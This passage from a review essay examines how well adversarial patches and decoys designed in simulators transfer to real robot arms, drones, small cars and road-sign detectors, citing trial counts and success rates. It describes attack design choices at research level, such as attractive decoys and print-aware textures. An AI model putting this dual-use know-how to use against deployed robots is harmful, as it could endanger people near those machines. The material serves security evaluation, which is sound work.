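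### Decoys for a robot arm

It takes less work to keep an ordinary simulator and make only the attack object differentiable. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues tried this by drawing differentiable objects over CARLA's images. The textures caused large deviations in CARLA, but the team left open whether such attacks could work in the real world. Lee and colleagues used the same kind of hybrid renderer for the decoys that drew a robot arm away from a soup can, and they tested them on a real robot.

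The arm's camera sits on its wrist, so the decoy fills more of the image as the gripper gets closer. From far away the camera can make out only large areas of colour, while fine detail matters at close range. Lee and colleagues therefore began with mostly distant views and gradually shifted to closer ones, a schedule they call coarse-to-fine. In simulation, the arm went for the decoy in 80 per cent of trials with this schedule, compared with 74 per cent when they mixed all distances from the start and 67 per cent when they began with the close views.

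They also found that the attack had to attract the arm. A texture optimised only to disrupt the arm's normal actions made the arm fail in 15 per cent of simulated trials. The arm would start to go wrong, the decoy would leave the camera's view, and the policy would recover. A decoy that draws the arm towards itself stays in view, so it keeps misleading the policy.

The object's shape mattered for a similar reason. A flat pattern looks narrower and more distorted as the camera moves to the side. At viewing angles of up to 10 degrees, a flat pattern drew the simulated arm towards it in 73 per cent of trials, and a solid object did so in 78 per cent. Between 70 and 90 degrees, the rates fell to 11 per cent for the flat pattern and 34 per cent for the solid object. Lee and colleagues optimised both in the same rendering set-up, so the difference probably comes from the shape.

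The researchers ran the physical tests in two scenes, one with the soup can as the correct target and one with a cube-shaped target. In each scene they tested a cube decoy and a cylinder decoy for 30 trials, combining five starting positions for the gripper with six arrangements of the objects. The arm counted as reaching an object if the gripper came within 10 centimetres of it and no other object was closer. They had varied the lighting during optimisation to help the textures work in a real room.

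The table shows the targeted success rates. The last column gives the 95 per cent Wilson interval for the real rate, which indicates how much chance alone could have shifted it with only 30 trials.

| Proper target | Decoy | Simulation | Real arm | Real trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup can | Cube | 71.6% | 60.0% | 18 of 30 | 42–75% |
| Soup can | Cylinder | 76.2% | 73.3% | 22 of 30 | 56–86% |
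| Cube-shaped object | Cube | 72.8% | 50.0% | 15 of 30 | 33–67% |
| Cube-shaped object | Cylinder | 75.4% | 53.3% | 16 of 30 | 36–70% |

The average fell by about 15 points, from 74.0 per cent in simulation to 59.2 per cent on the real arm. The drop was about the same, from 83.4 to 68.3 per cent, when the count included every failure to reach the proper target, even if the arm missed both objects.

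This is the best support for a moderate loss, though the average hides a difference between the scenes. With the soup can, both simulated rates lie inside the intervals for the real ones, so the results are compatible with no loss, but with the cube-shaped target both simulated rates lie above the intervals. The two scenes had almost the same average in simulation, 73.9 and 74.1 per cent, but on the real arm the averages were 66.7 and 51.7 per cent. That gap could be chance, but if it isn't, the simulation didn't show in which scene the arm was more vulnerable.

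Pooling all 120 trials gives an interval of about 50 to 68 per cent, so the true average loss could be anywhere from about 7 to 24 points. That range is too narrow to forecast another lab's result, because it accounts only for chance variation between repeated trials, not for differences in printer, camera or policy.

Lee and colleagues blame the loss on lighting, shadows and print quality, and they tested the effect of lighting on the real arm. Under three dim and two bright settings, the arm went for the decoy in about 50 to 57 per cent of trials in the soup-can scene and 47 to 53 per cent in the other. The rates dropped to 37 and 33 per cent when a monitor cast changing light over the scene during the task. Varying the brightness from one picture to the next is easy in a simulator, but it doesn't reproduce light that shifts while the arm is moving.

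The attack also weakened when the decoy was partly hidden. With 40 to 70 per cent of the decoy covered, the targeted rate was 43 per cent in the soup-can scene and 37 per cent in the other. When the researchers moved the decoy during the task, the rates were 47 and 40 per cent. These rates are still high, which shows that the real attack tolerates rough conditions. But the tests were not matched in simulation, so they do not show whether a simulator would have predicted how well the attack held up.

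Texture designers expect some loss from such causes. *Tex3D* (2026), which makes adversarial textures for VLA models, warns that a texture optimised only digitally may weaken on a physical object because the viewpoint, lighting and camera image change.

### The missing control on the arm

Lee and colleagues do not report how often the real arm failed without an adversarial decoy. Their project page shows only one trial without a decoy, in which the arm reached its proper target. They also don't report a physical test with a plain or randomly coloured cube.

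This gap affects the size of the loss. If the arm never failed on clean trials in simulation but failed on 10 per cent of them in the real room, the net attack effect would be about 83 points in simulation and 58 on the real arm, a loss of 25 points instead of 15. More clean failures on the real arm would make the loss larger, and clean failures in simulation would make it smaller. Real robots usually have more ways to fail than simulated ones, so the published comparison may overstate how well the attack transfers.

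The targeted rate is more reliable evidence, because a confused arm would often miss both objects. But there were few objects on the table, and a policy that looks for a can might sometimes reach for any bright cylinder. Thirty trials with a plain cylinder would have shown how much of the 73 per cent was due to the pattern.

*Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026) shows that physical tests of an attack can include an unattacked control. It studies a different kind of attack, which tampers with the shapes a simulator uses to calculate contact while a grasping policy is learning. A normal policy and a poisoned one were each tested on a 3D-printed sugar box, mustard bottle and mug. Each policy faced the same 20 random positions of each object three times, for 360 physical trials in total. Because errors in estimating an object's position can spoil a grasp by themselves, the paper defines the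 real-world drop as the normal policy's success rate minus the poisoned policy's, which is the same measure as the net attack effect.

### Patches that fly

The drone experiment is often useful to people who defend this view, but it began from photographs, not a simulator. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues, 2023) proposed that one drone could control where another flew by carrying a printed patch into its view, and tested the idea on recorded images. The follow-up, *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023), tested it with both drones in flight.

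The attack targeted PULP-Frontnet, a network designed for the Crazyflie, a tiny research drone. The network uses a camera image of 160 by 96 pixels to estimate where a person is relative to the drone and which way the person is facing. The drone's controller uses the estimate to keep the person in the centre of the view. If a patch makes the network place the person too far to the left, the drone will move to follow that false position.

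Hanfeld and colleagues computed the patches by pasting them into recorded images, 4,028 from the network's public test set and 2,116 they collected in flight in their own lab. They chose false positions for the network to report, then adjusted the patches and their placement in the image until the network's estimates came as close as possible to those positions. To prepare the patches for real flight, they randomly distorted the perspective and added noise to the images.

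The backgrounds were real, and some came from the lab itself, so the attack never had to transfer from computer-generated scenery to real scenery. It did have to still work when the pasted square became a printed sheet on a moving drone. Its success therefore supports the claim that an attack designed on a computer can work on a physical machine, but it is weak evidence about simulators.

The drone's hardware also requires a *quantised* network, which stores its parameters as integers so that it can run on a very small processor. The researchers tested on recorded images whether patches designed for the full-precision version would still work on the quantised one. With an older method, which fixes each patch at a random place, the average error was 0.40 for patches designed on the full-precision version and 0.16 for those designed on the quantised version. When the researchers optimised patches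 and places together, the errors were 0.052 and 0.046 respectively. Designing patches on a slightly different copy of the network could therefore make an attack much less accurate or barely affect it, depending on the method. The team had to write its own implementation to fly the network because the original firmware was not public.

For the flights, the researchers prepared two patches for five false positions. They printed one patch on each side of a sheet, which the attacking drone carried and could turn around. A program used the positions of both drones to choose which patch to show and where to put it, in order to steer the victim along a smooth curve that reached up to half a metre to either side of the middle. The researchers measured the victim's average distance from this path.

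| What was in the flight space | Average distance from the attacker's path | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Victim and person | 0.57 m | 0.25 m |
| Victim and attacker | 0.47 m | 0.24 m |
| Victim, person and attacker | 0.34 m | 0.22 m |

Hanfeld and colleagues explain that the person's movement contributed to the result in the last row, which looks like the strongest. In the second half of that flight, the victim stopped following the attacker and followed the person, who happened to be walking where the attacker wanted the victim to go.

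That leaves an improvement of 10 centimetres, from 0.57 to 0.47 metres, which is small compared with the variation within each flight. The 0.57 metres is also an odd baseline, because it depends on where the person walked. A victim that hovered at the middle of the path would have stayed within half a metre of it, and about 0.32 metres from it on average if the path was shaped like a sine wave. So the distances are weak evidence that the attacker had fine control over the victim.

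The drone's behaviour in the third flight is more persuasive than its score. The network's only task was to find people, yet the drone under attack followed the patch for part of the flight while a person was in view. The researchers conclude that the patch distracted the drone from tracking the person, which seems fair. However, they don't give the number of repeated flights, and they flew no control with a blank or random sheet, although they had already compared the patches with random noise on recorded images.

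Drag from the sheet partly explains the large distances. It kept the attacking drone from flying fast, and a slow attacker can't always get its patch to the right place in time. A better pattern wouldn't help with that. Tests on recorded images can't reveal this kind of problem, because software can paste a patch wherever the attacker wants it.

### Which demonstrations get published

These teams were all proposing new attacks, and a working physical demonstration makes an attack look more important. A team whose printed cube had no effect on the arm might improve the texture and print another, or leave the real-robot test out of the paper. Readers would then see mostly the attacks that carried over.

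Selective publication could make attacks appear to transfer better than they do. In an invented example, ten teams each design a decoy that works in 75 per cent of simulated trials. On real robots, five of the decoys work in 60 per cent of trials and the other five in only 5 per cent. If only the first five teams publish, the published results show an average loss of 15 percentage points, while the average loss across all ten decoys is 42.5 points.

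The objection does not undermine the claim that such transfer happens. Suppose that a plain cube would have drawn the Fetch arm in 10 per cent of trials. A pattern with no effect would then draw the arm in 15 or more of 30 trials less than once in 20 million attempts, and the lowest of the four decoy results was 15. Luck and selective publication could not explain results that unlikely. They could be explained if plain cubes drew the arm much more often than 10 per cent of the time, which is another reason to want the missing control.

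Researchers have also published weak results. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues published the monitor test, and Hanfeld and colleagues disclosed the person's help, although it undermined their best figure. The small-car and segmentation studies reported that attacks did less damage on a real car or in a real street. The purpose of those papers was to evaluate attacks, so a weak attack was still a finding. It is less clear whether the Fetch decoy study would have been published if the decoys had drawn the arm in only two of 30 trials.

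So the objection mainly casts doubt on the word "moderate". The 15-point figure comes from one robot with one type of camera. In the only other test that took a pattern from a simulated scene to a physical object, the car with the monitor, the attack lost more than three quarters of its effect. We can't tell from a handful of published successes whether most attacks behave like the decoys or like the monitor.

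Teams could reduce the problem by fixing the pattern and the number of trials before the first physical run, and by reporting every pattern they printed. The averages over five attacks on the robot car are a step in this direction, because they include the attacks that did little. A team that reports only its best pattern is measuring what an attacker could achieve after several attempts. A security engineer may well want that number, but it is too high as an estimate of how often the next pattern from the simulator will work.

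## The case that simulation understates physical vulnerability

Published attacks are the ones that someone found and that worked, but an engineer deciding whether a robot is safe must also consider attacks that nobody found in the simulator. On the third view, there are many of these. A real machine already has to contend with glare and motion blur, so a smaller disturbance is enough to make it fail. Searches in simulation are often weak, and they can't find vulnerabilities that depend on something the simulator leaves out.

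*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of error "false confidence", in which the simulator is easier than reality and so does not reveal failures of the real system. It calls the opposite error a false alarm. The small-car study's adversarial mismatches were all false alarms or exaggerations, but the other half of that study suggests false confidence.

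### Less room for error

Stocco and colleagues also tested their three driving networks with ordinary image corruptions that were not optimised to cause a crash. For each lap, software added one of 19 effects, such as blur, fog, noise or a change in contrast, to every camera frame at one of five strengths. On the real car, the camera and the room had already altered the image before the software added its effect. Testing every combination on all three networks produced 285 pairs of simulated and real laps, which the team scored the same way as the attacked laps.

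Severity was equal in 165 pairs, higher on the real car in 76 and higher in the simulator in 44. Mean severity was 37 per cent higher on the real car for DAVE-2, 29 per cent higher for Chauffeur and 2 per cent higher for Epoch.

The number of failures barely changed, from 197 laps in the simulator to 206 on the real track, but the real car recovered less often. It left the track for good on 191 laps, compared with 152 in the simulator, and strayed but came back on 15, compared with 45. One would expect this of a car with less room for error.

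The severity figures in this table are averages over the three networks.

| Corruption | Laps in each setting | Failures, simulator | Failures, real car | Severity, simulator | Severity, real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 45 | 43 | 8.9 | 9.3 |
| Blur | 75 | 54 | 62 | 7.3 | 10.4 |
| Weather effects | 60 | 56 | 53 | 11.7 | 11.1 |
| Brightness, contrast, saturation | 45 | 27 | 38 | 6.8 | 10.8 |
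| Reduced resolution | 45 | 15 | 10 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

Nearly all of the gap comes from blur and from changes to brightness, contrast and saturation. A camera on a moving car in a real room already produces some blur and uneven light, which may be why adding a little more causes trouble. But a real camera also adds noise, and extra noise was hardly worse on the real car than in simulation. Some of the gap may also come from training, because the networks for the two settings learned from different images.

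These results support the premise that real conditions leave a policy less margin for error, but not the conclusion that attacks are more dangerous in reality, because the same cars showed the opposite pattern under adversarial perturbations. For example, Chauffeur did worse on the real track than in the simulator under corruptions, but did better on the track under attack.

A simple model shows how both can happen. Suppose a car fails when $s + a > m$, where $m$ is how far it can drift from the centre of the track, $s$ is the drift that ordinary conditions cause and $a$ is the drift that the attack adds. If $m$ is the same in both settings, the real car is closer to failure than the simulated one only when

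$$s_{\text{real}} - s_{\text{sim}} > a_{\text{sim}} - a_{\text{real}}$$

Simulation understates vulnerability only if the extra strain of real conditions exceeds the strength the attack loses there. For example, suppose a car can drift 26 centimetres before it leaves the track (the other figures here are invented). In simulation, ordinary conditions cause 2 centimetres of drift and the attack adds 20, so the car stays on. On the real track, ordinary conditions cause 10. If the attack still adds 18, the car leaves the track even though the attack is weaker. If the attack adds only 10, the car stays on with more room than it had in simulation. Drifts don't simply add up in a closed loop, but this is still the right comparison. A printed patch has more chances to lose strength than the digital perturbations on the small car did.

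### Failures the simulator hid, and failures it invented

In a later experiment, simulation gave false confidence even without image corruption. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares a small car's runs around obstacles on indoor tracks with the same runs in a simulated copy. One of the two driving systems tested located obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path. In the harder of two layouts in the main room, it failed on four of eight real runs and none of the eight simulated ones. When the researchers gave the planner the obstacles' true positions, it completed all eight runs in both settings. The simulated sensor was too accurate, which hid a weakness in the system's perception.

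The other system was a DAVE-2 network trained on real images from that room. In an unfamiliar room with a busier background, it completed all three simulated runs but failed all three real ones. In the harder layout of the main room, it failed all five simulated runs but completed all five real ones. Because the simulator overstated the network's performance in one setting and understated it in the other, its results can't be corrected by assuming that reality is always somewhat worse.

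The team also tried *mixed reality*, in which software adds virtual obstacles to a real car's sensor data as it drives. This produced the same number of failures as the real runs in every layout. That is encouraging for tests with ordinary obstacles, but the method would be less reliable for adversarial patterns, because an overlay skips the step in which a camera films a printed sheet or a screen. The neural-rendering attacks on the robot car lost most of their strength at that step.

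### Attacks that the search misses

A policy's measured vulnerability in simulation is only as high as the best attack somebody has found. If Lee and colleagues had tried only the texture meant to disrupt the Fetch arm, and not the ones that attracted it, they would have thought the policy fairly robust.

Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation*, attribute weak searches for attacks to the lack of gradients in ordinary simulators. Researchers often optimise a pattern outside the simulator and then insert it into a scene, where the light and materials change its appearance and may make the attack fail. Their software, UNDREAM, optimises the pattern through the rendered scene by connecting Unreal Engine, the game engine CARLA runs on, to Mitsuba, a renderer that provides gradients.

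In each round, Unreal draws the object with its current texture in a full scene that includes weather, shadows and moving figures. The network under attack processes the images, and the software calculates how far the network's output is from what the attacker wants. Mitsuba holds a matching copy of the object and camera for every frame, and uses it to work out how each part of the texture should change. Unreal then uses the new texture in the next round. The object can have any shape, and the team tried a sphere, a bin, a car and an umbrella.

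They attacked DETR, a network that finds and labels objects in images. Without an attack, its classification accuracy was 100 per cent. It fell to 33 per cent with the tightest of four limits on how much the texture could change, and to 9.5 per cent with the loosest. Mean average precision, a score for finding objects and labelling them correctly, fell from 100 to between 45.3 and 14.3, depending on the limit and the search method. (The paper's text gives a low of 6.9, which doesn't appear in its own table of results.)

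The two search methods in that table show, on a small scale, how much a better search can strengthen an attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated steps along the gradient while keeping the texture within its limit, and Auto-PGD is a variant of it. With the second-tightest limit, PGD lowered the precision score to 45.0 and Auto-PGD lowered it to 32.8, so running only one method could have understated the simulated danger by about 12 points. With the loosest limit, PGD did slightly better.

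However, Phute and colleagues don't measure how much optimising inside the scene improves the attack. They report no score for a random texture or for one made outside the simulator and then inserted. Their evidence that inserted patterns are less effective is an illustration of one failed attack and a citation. They also didn't test the textures on a physical object. The results are open-loop, because DETR's output didn't control anything.

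The Pisa group's billboards are a partial comparison. Even patches fitted to the exact geometry of the CARLA scene had little effect, so the closer search found no serious hidden weakness.

A better search could also make the simulator's figures less realistic, because an optimiser that can follow a renderer more closely can more easily exploit quirks that no real camera shares. This may partly explain why the robot car team's attacks weakened when the team moved them from the learned copy to CARLA. Weak search is therefore a good reason to distrust a low success rate in simulation, but it gives little reason to expect a physical attack to outperform the strongest simulated one.

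### When simulators disagree

If simulators left out nothing important, two good ones would agree. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* with PeVi, an industrial system that warns drivers about pedestrians. They ran the same software in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They kept the scene simple, with a car on a straight road, one pedestrian crossing from the right, no buildings, and no shadow under the pedestrian.

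A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting point, direction and speed to find situations in which the two came dangerously close. It produced 400 scenarios in each simulator, all involving a collision or a near miss. Borg and colleagues counted a scenario as unsafe if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. They then replayed every scenario in the other simulator.

| Scenarios | Number | Unsafe in the other simulator | Safe in the other simulator |
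|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in PreScan | 229 | 78 | 151 |
| Safe in PreScan | 171 | 38 | 133 |
| Unsafe in Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 | 24 |
| Safe in Pro-SiVIC | 164 | 0 | 164 |

An engineer using only PreScan would have marked 171 scenarios as safe, but 38 of them, or 22 per cent, were unsafe in Pro-SiVIC. Replaying scenarios in the other direction found none that went from safe to unsafe. Of the 151 scenarios that went from unsafe to safe, 45 did so because PeVi detected the pedestrian, and the rest because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. So the simulators differed both in how things moved and in what the sensors picked up. Speed was the only warning sign that held in both simulators, with PeVi missing the pedestrian in every scenario where the car travelled at 72 kilometres an hour or more.

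Borg and colleagues show that passing a test can depend on the choice of simulator, even in an almost empty scene, and they recommend testing in more than one. They had no physical car to check the simulators against, so their results don't show that either simulator understates real danger.

*Two is Better Than One*, a later paper, combines simulators for a different purpose, which is to predict when a lane-keeping network will fail. It uses two general-purpose driving simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, as "digital siblings". It groups test roads by features such as the number of curves, estimates the failure probability for each group in each simulator, and multiplies the two estimates. The paper compares these predictions with failures in a third simulator, the small car's digital twin, and not with failures of the physical car. For DAVE-2 trained on simulated images, the combined estimates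 had a correlation of 0.71 with the twin's failure probabilities, compared with 0.65 and 0.58 for the simulators separately. A single simulator did better than the pair in two of six comparisons.

Multiplying the probabilities removes false alarms at the risk of missing real failures. If a network never fails on a group of roads in BeamNG and fails 80 per cent of the time in Udacity, the product is zero. Someone worried about false confidence would instead investigate any road that caused a failure in either simulator.

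Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, also favour failures on which simulators agree. Their program, MultiSim, runs each test road in several simulators during the search and concentrates on roads where the results match. They call a failure valid if it occurs in all three simulators they used. Of MultiSim's failures, 70 per cent were valid, compared with 65 per cent for digital siblings and 47 per cent for searches in one simulator. This saves engineers from investigating failures caused by software quirks. But if only one of the three simulators models some real hazard, a failure caused by that hazard could show up only there and would count as invalid.

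Studies in this field often provide little physical confirmation. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, and only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as image similarity together with driving behaviour. If a study shows only that its simulated images look more realistic, an engineer can't tell from it whether the simulator still misses failures.

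### When the search comes back empty

An engineer who finds a successful attack in simulation can print the pattern and try it on the real machine, wasting only some effort if it fails. If the search finds nothing, the engineer has no specific attack to test. The policy may be robust, but the optimiser may also have been poor, or the attack may depend on something the simulator doesn't contain, such as the way a camera adjusts to glare.

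More testing of the same kind doesn't remove this problem. If 300 randomly chosen patterns all fail to disrupt a policy, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such patterns would succeed. But an attacker doesn't choose at random and needs only one pattern that works. The attacker also doesn't have to use the defender's simulator, or any simulator, as the drone patches showed.

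In the corruption tests by Stocco and colleagues, the real car failed on 25 of 86 laps that the simulated car had completed, nearly all of them with corrupted images. The network's uncertainty in simulation partly predicted these failures. Selecting the laps on which it was more uncertain than usual caught 21 of the 25 failures and left out 44 laps that would otherwise have needed physical testing. This might not work for attacks, because an optimised pattern can make a network err without raising its uncertainty. Chauffeur's four simulated passes under attack held on the real track, but even if half of such passes failed in reality, all four would hold about 6 per cent of the time.

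All this could create false confidence, but showing that simulation understates the danger of adversarial patches would require a patch that does more harm on a real machine than in the simulator. None of the paired experiments described so far found one. The Fetch decoys and the patterns on the robot car's monitor all had less effect in reality than in simulation.

The overlay comes closest to an exception, because it pushed the real robot car further off course than the simulated one. But software delivered the pattern to the network almost intact, and no printed sign or screen in these experiments has done that yet.

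## Whether the pattern survives rendering, printing and the camera

The pattern that misled the robot car lost most of its strength between the monitor and the car's camera. Every physical attack goes through similar steps. A printer or screen turns pixel values into colours, light falls on them, the pattern looks smaller from a distance, and the camera's lens, sensor and processing chip turn the result back into pixel values. Simulators include most of these steps in a simplified form, and an attack can come to depend on details that the simplified steps preserve but the real ones don't.

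### Ink and light

An image file stores each pixel of a pattern as three numbers, for red, green and blue. A simulator normally treats these numbers as the colour of the surface. A printer can't reproduce every colour in the file, because its inks cover a limited range, called the gamut. It replaces a colour outside the gamut with one inside it, so two shades that differ in the file can come out identical on paper. If the attack relies on the contrast between those shades, it fails once the pattern is printed.

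Attackers often add a penalty, the Non-Printability Score, that grows as the pattern's colours move away from those a printer can produce. *AdvScene* (2026) lists it among the usual constraints on physical attacks, along with a total variation penalty that discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Both make the pattern easier to print, but they also rule out colours and details that might have made the attack stronger.

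*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compared digital patches with their printed versions and found that 99.34 per cent of the pixels differed. This figure makes the difference sound larger than it is, because it counts even the smallest change. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) found that a photographed patch was less saturated, or greyer, than the original file. The same paper tried a simple digital imitation of the physical patch, which performed about as well as the original. This was contrary to what the researchers had seen in the real world, so the imitation must have left out something important.

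A more careful approach is to measure the inks first. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) did this for patterns meant for cameras looking almost straight down at vehicles. The attack's success rate was 12.1 per cent in simulation, and a small physical test put an upper bound of 13.3 per cent on the real rate. The real rate could therefore match the simulated one or be close to zero. The physical test also used a diecast model car under indoor lights, so even a clear difference between the two rates could have come from the renderer, the printer, the printed material or the model.

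Once the pattern is on a surface, its appearance depends on the light. A matte surface reflects a share of the light that reaches it, while a glossy one also reflects the lamp or the window, which can cover part of the pattern with white glare. A simulator often gives the whole patch one uniform material and approximates the reflections of its surroundings. A shadow that falls across part of a real patch adds a strong line that was not in the design and lowers the contrast of the shaded part.

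### How many pixels the pattern gets

For a flat patch facing a camera with no lens distortion, the width in pixels is

$$w = \frac{N\,W}{2\,d\,\tan(\theta/2)}$$

where $W$ is the patch's real width, $d$ is its distance, $N$ is the width of the image in pixels and $\theta$ is the camera's horizontal field of view. Take an image 640 pixels wide and a field of view of 90 degrees, for which the tangent is 1. The patch is 50 centimetres wide and consists of coloured squares, 40 to a row, each 1.25 centimetres across.

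| Distance | Width of the patch | Width of one square |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 80 pixels | 2 pixels |
| 4 m | 40 pixels | 1 pixel |
| 10 m | 16 pixels | 0.4 pixels |

Beyond 4 metres, each square is smaller than a pixel. At 10 metres, a pixel covers about six squares and records roughly their average colour, so a fine checkerboard of red and green turns into a dull, even yellow. Only features larger than the squares can still affect the network. When the patch is viewed from 60 degrees to the side, its width appears halved, so the squares become narrower than a pixel at 2 metres.

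Many networks also shrink the camera image before processing it. If this one shrank its input to 160 pixels across, the width of the images in the drone experiment, the limit would drop from 4 metres to 1 metre.

Simulators handle perspective and distance well because both are geometric. A pattern therefore loses detail at a distance in simulation too, as it probably did on the Pisa group's billboards. A simulator can still show the pattern more sharply than a real camera would if its virtual lens is always in perfect focus.

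In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) used a real camera to measure the effect of distance. They printed patches in three sizes, fixed them to a small stop sign and placed the sign in front of a QCar, a scale-model research car. With the car and sign stationary, the car's detector recorded its confidence that the object was a stop sign for 15 seconds. As a control, they repeated the test with plain white and black squares. The table gives results for the largest size, averaged over the two plain squares and the three optimised patches.

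| Distance | Confidence with no patch | Change with a plain square | Change with an optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.25 | −0.35 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

At 30 centimetres, the optimised pattern lowered confidence by 0.10 more than a plain square did. By 45 centimetres this difference had disappeared, and any remaining effect came from covering part of the sign. The patch filled about 14 per cent of the image at the closest distance, which implies less than 2 per cent at 90 centimetres. The smallest patches give the clearest evidence that the pattern itself worked, because at 30 centimetres they lowered confidence by 0.18 on average, while plain squares of the same size left it almost unchanged.

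Some of the weakness may come from the change of detector rather than the camera, because D'Urso and colleagues designed the patches against a larger version of the detector than the one running on the car. They also give no matching success rates from simulation, so their results show how quickly a printed pattern's effect weakens with distance, but not whether a simulator would have predicted that decline.

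### Lens, shutter and processing

A real lens bends straight lines, especially near the edge of the image, while the simplest virtual camera keeps them straight. To account for this in their training images, D'Urso and colleagues photographed backgrounds with the car's own camera, removed the distortion, pasted in signs and then put the distortion back. This is sensible, but they didn't repeat the work without it, so their results don't show how much it helped.

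Exposure changes the pattern's contrast. Most cameras brighten or darken the image automatically, so a bright window behind a patch can leave the patch almost black. When the image is overexposed, very light colours all reach the sensor's maximum value and become the same white. A simulator with fixed exposure doesn't reproduce either effect. CARLA can imitate automatic exposure and motion blur, but the user has to match its settings to the real camera.

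Motion blur matters more for a robot than for a camera on a tripod. Suppose the robot in the earlier example turns at 30 degrees a second and its camera's shutter stays open for a hundredth of a second. The image shifts by about 1.7 pixels during the exposure, which is most of the width of a square at 2 metres. Neighbouring squares blur together, although they would be visible at that distance if the robot were still.

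Sensor noise changes the pixels even when nothing moves. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* found that consecutive captures of an unchanged scene differed, in one comparison in 72 per cent of pixels. Random noise tends to average out over a large block of colour, so it should harm faint, fine patterns more than bold ones.

The camera's processor then corrects the colours, sharpens the image and may compress it. Common compression methods store colour less finely than brightness and discard faint detail, whereas a simulator usually passes uncompressed images straight to the network. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reports earlier research which found that differences between cameras strongly affected how stable an attack was. An attack that works on one robot may therefore fail on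 another with a different camera, even if both run the same network.

None of the robot experiments described so far varied blur, noise and compression one at a time on an adversarial pattern. The arguments above give good reasons to expect losses at these steps, but they don't show which loss is largest.

### Patches on fourteen thousand road signs

In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) tested how misleading a simple digital test can be. They built a dataset of 14,651 road signs in real street photographs and software that draws any patch onto a sign with the right perspective and lighting.

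For the perspective, they found the corners of each sign and calculated how a flat sign would have to tilt and shrink to fit them. For the lighting, they compared the photographed sign with a clean drawing of the same sign and estimated two numbers, which they then applied to the patch:

$$P' = \alpha P + \beta$$

$P$ is a colour value in the patch file and $P'$ is the value in the photograph. The factor $\alpha$ changes the contrast and $\beta$ changes the brightness. On a sign in the shade, $\alpha$ is small, so all the differences between colours in the patch shrink.

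They checked this method against 44 pairs of photographs, each showing a real sign with and without a printed patch. They drew the patch onto the photograph without one and compared the result with the other photograph. Full perspective placed the corners more accurately than simpler methods, with an average error of 1.13 compared with 1.72 for shifting and scaling alone. The colours were fairly close, with an error of 0.11, where 1 is presumably the whole range from black to white. A detector could still respond differently to the drawn and printed patches.

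For comparison, Hingun and colleagues set up a test like those in many earlier papers. They took one clean drawing of each type of sign, tilted it slightly, pasted it at random onto a photograph, and designed and tested the patches on the resulting images. They counted an attack as successful only if the detector missed or mislabelled a sign it had recognised without the patch.

The table shows success rates for three detectors before and after adversarial training, which is training on images that contain patches. The small patch is a square about 25 centimetres across. The large attack uses two patches, each with twice that area.

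| Detector | Small patch, simple test | Small patch, realistic test | Large attack, simple test | Large attack, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, trained on patches | 43.9% | 5.1% | 98.8% | 53.6% |
| YOLOF, trained on patches | 73.4% | 12.7% | 98.9% | 64.3% |
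| DINO, trained on patches | 22.6% | 0.1% | 52.7% | 4.3% |

The simple test overstated the attack's success rate against every detector, by 22 to 61 percentage points with the small patch. Hingun and colleagues conclude that success on synthetic images doesn't predict success on realistic ones. Even the ranking of sign types by success rate differed between the two.

The order of the detectors held up better. The Spearman correlation between the two tests works out at 0.66 to 0.77, depending on patch size, though that rests on only six detectors. An engineer relying on the simple test could still have rejected a defence that worked. Under that test with a small patch, YOLOF with adversarial training looked as easy to fool as Faster R-CNN without it, but under the realistic test YOLOF was three times as hard to fool.

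Lighting accounted for much of the overstatement. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting correction but kept the correct perspective, the attack's success rose by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 points for Faster R-CNN. Without that correction, a pasted patch keeps its full contrast even on a sign in deep shade, which a printed patch could not do. Simplifying the perspective made much less difference.

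They also applied patches designed on the clean drawings to the photographs and tested them against the detectors with adversarial training. Their success rate fell from 44 to 3 per cent for Faster R-CNN, from 73 to 12 per cent for YOLOF and from 23 to 0.4 per cent for DINO. Patches designed on the photographs did little or no better, so most of the drop came from the harder conditions rather than from designing the patches on drawings.

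REAP is still a digital test. It leaves out glare, the edges of shadows and the printer's limits on colour, each of which would probably weaken a patch further. But the attacker in this comparison had only 50 photographs of each type of sign, and someone with more might have made stronger patches. The results show that two digital tests can differ by 50 points even when nothing has been printed, so a paper that reports a drop from "digital" to "physical" has to specify which digital test it started from.

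### When the sampled conditions miss the real ones

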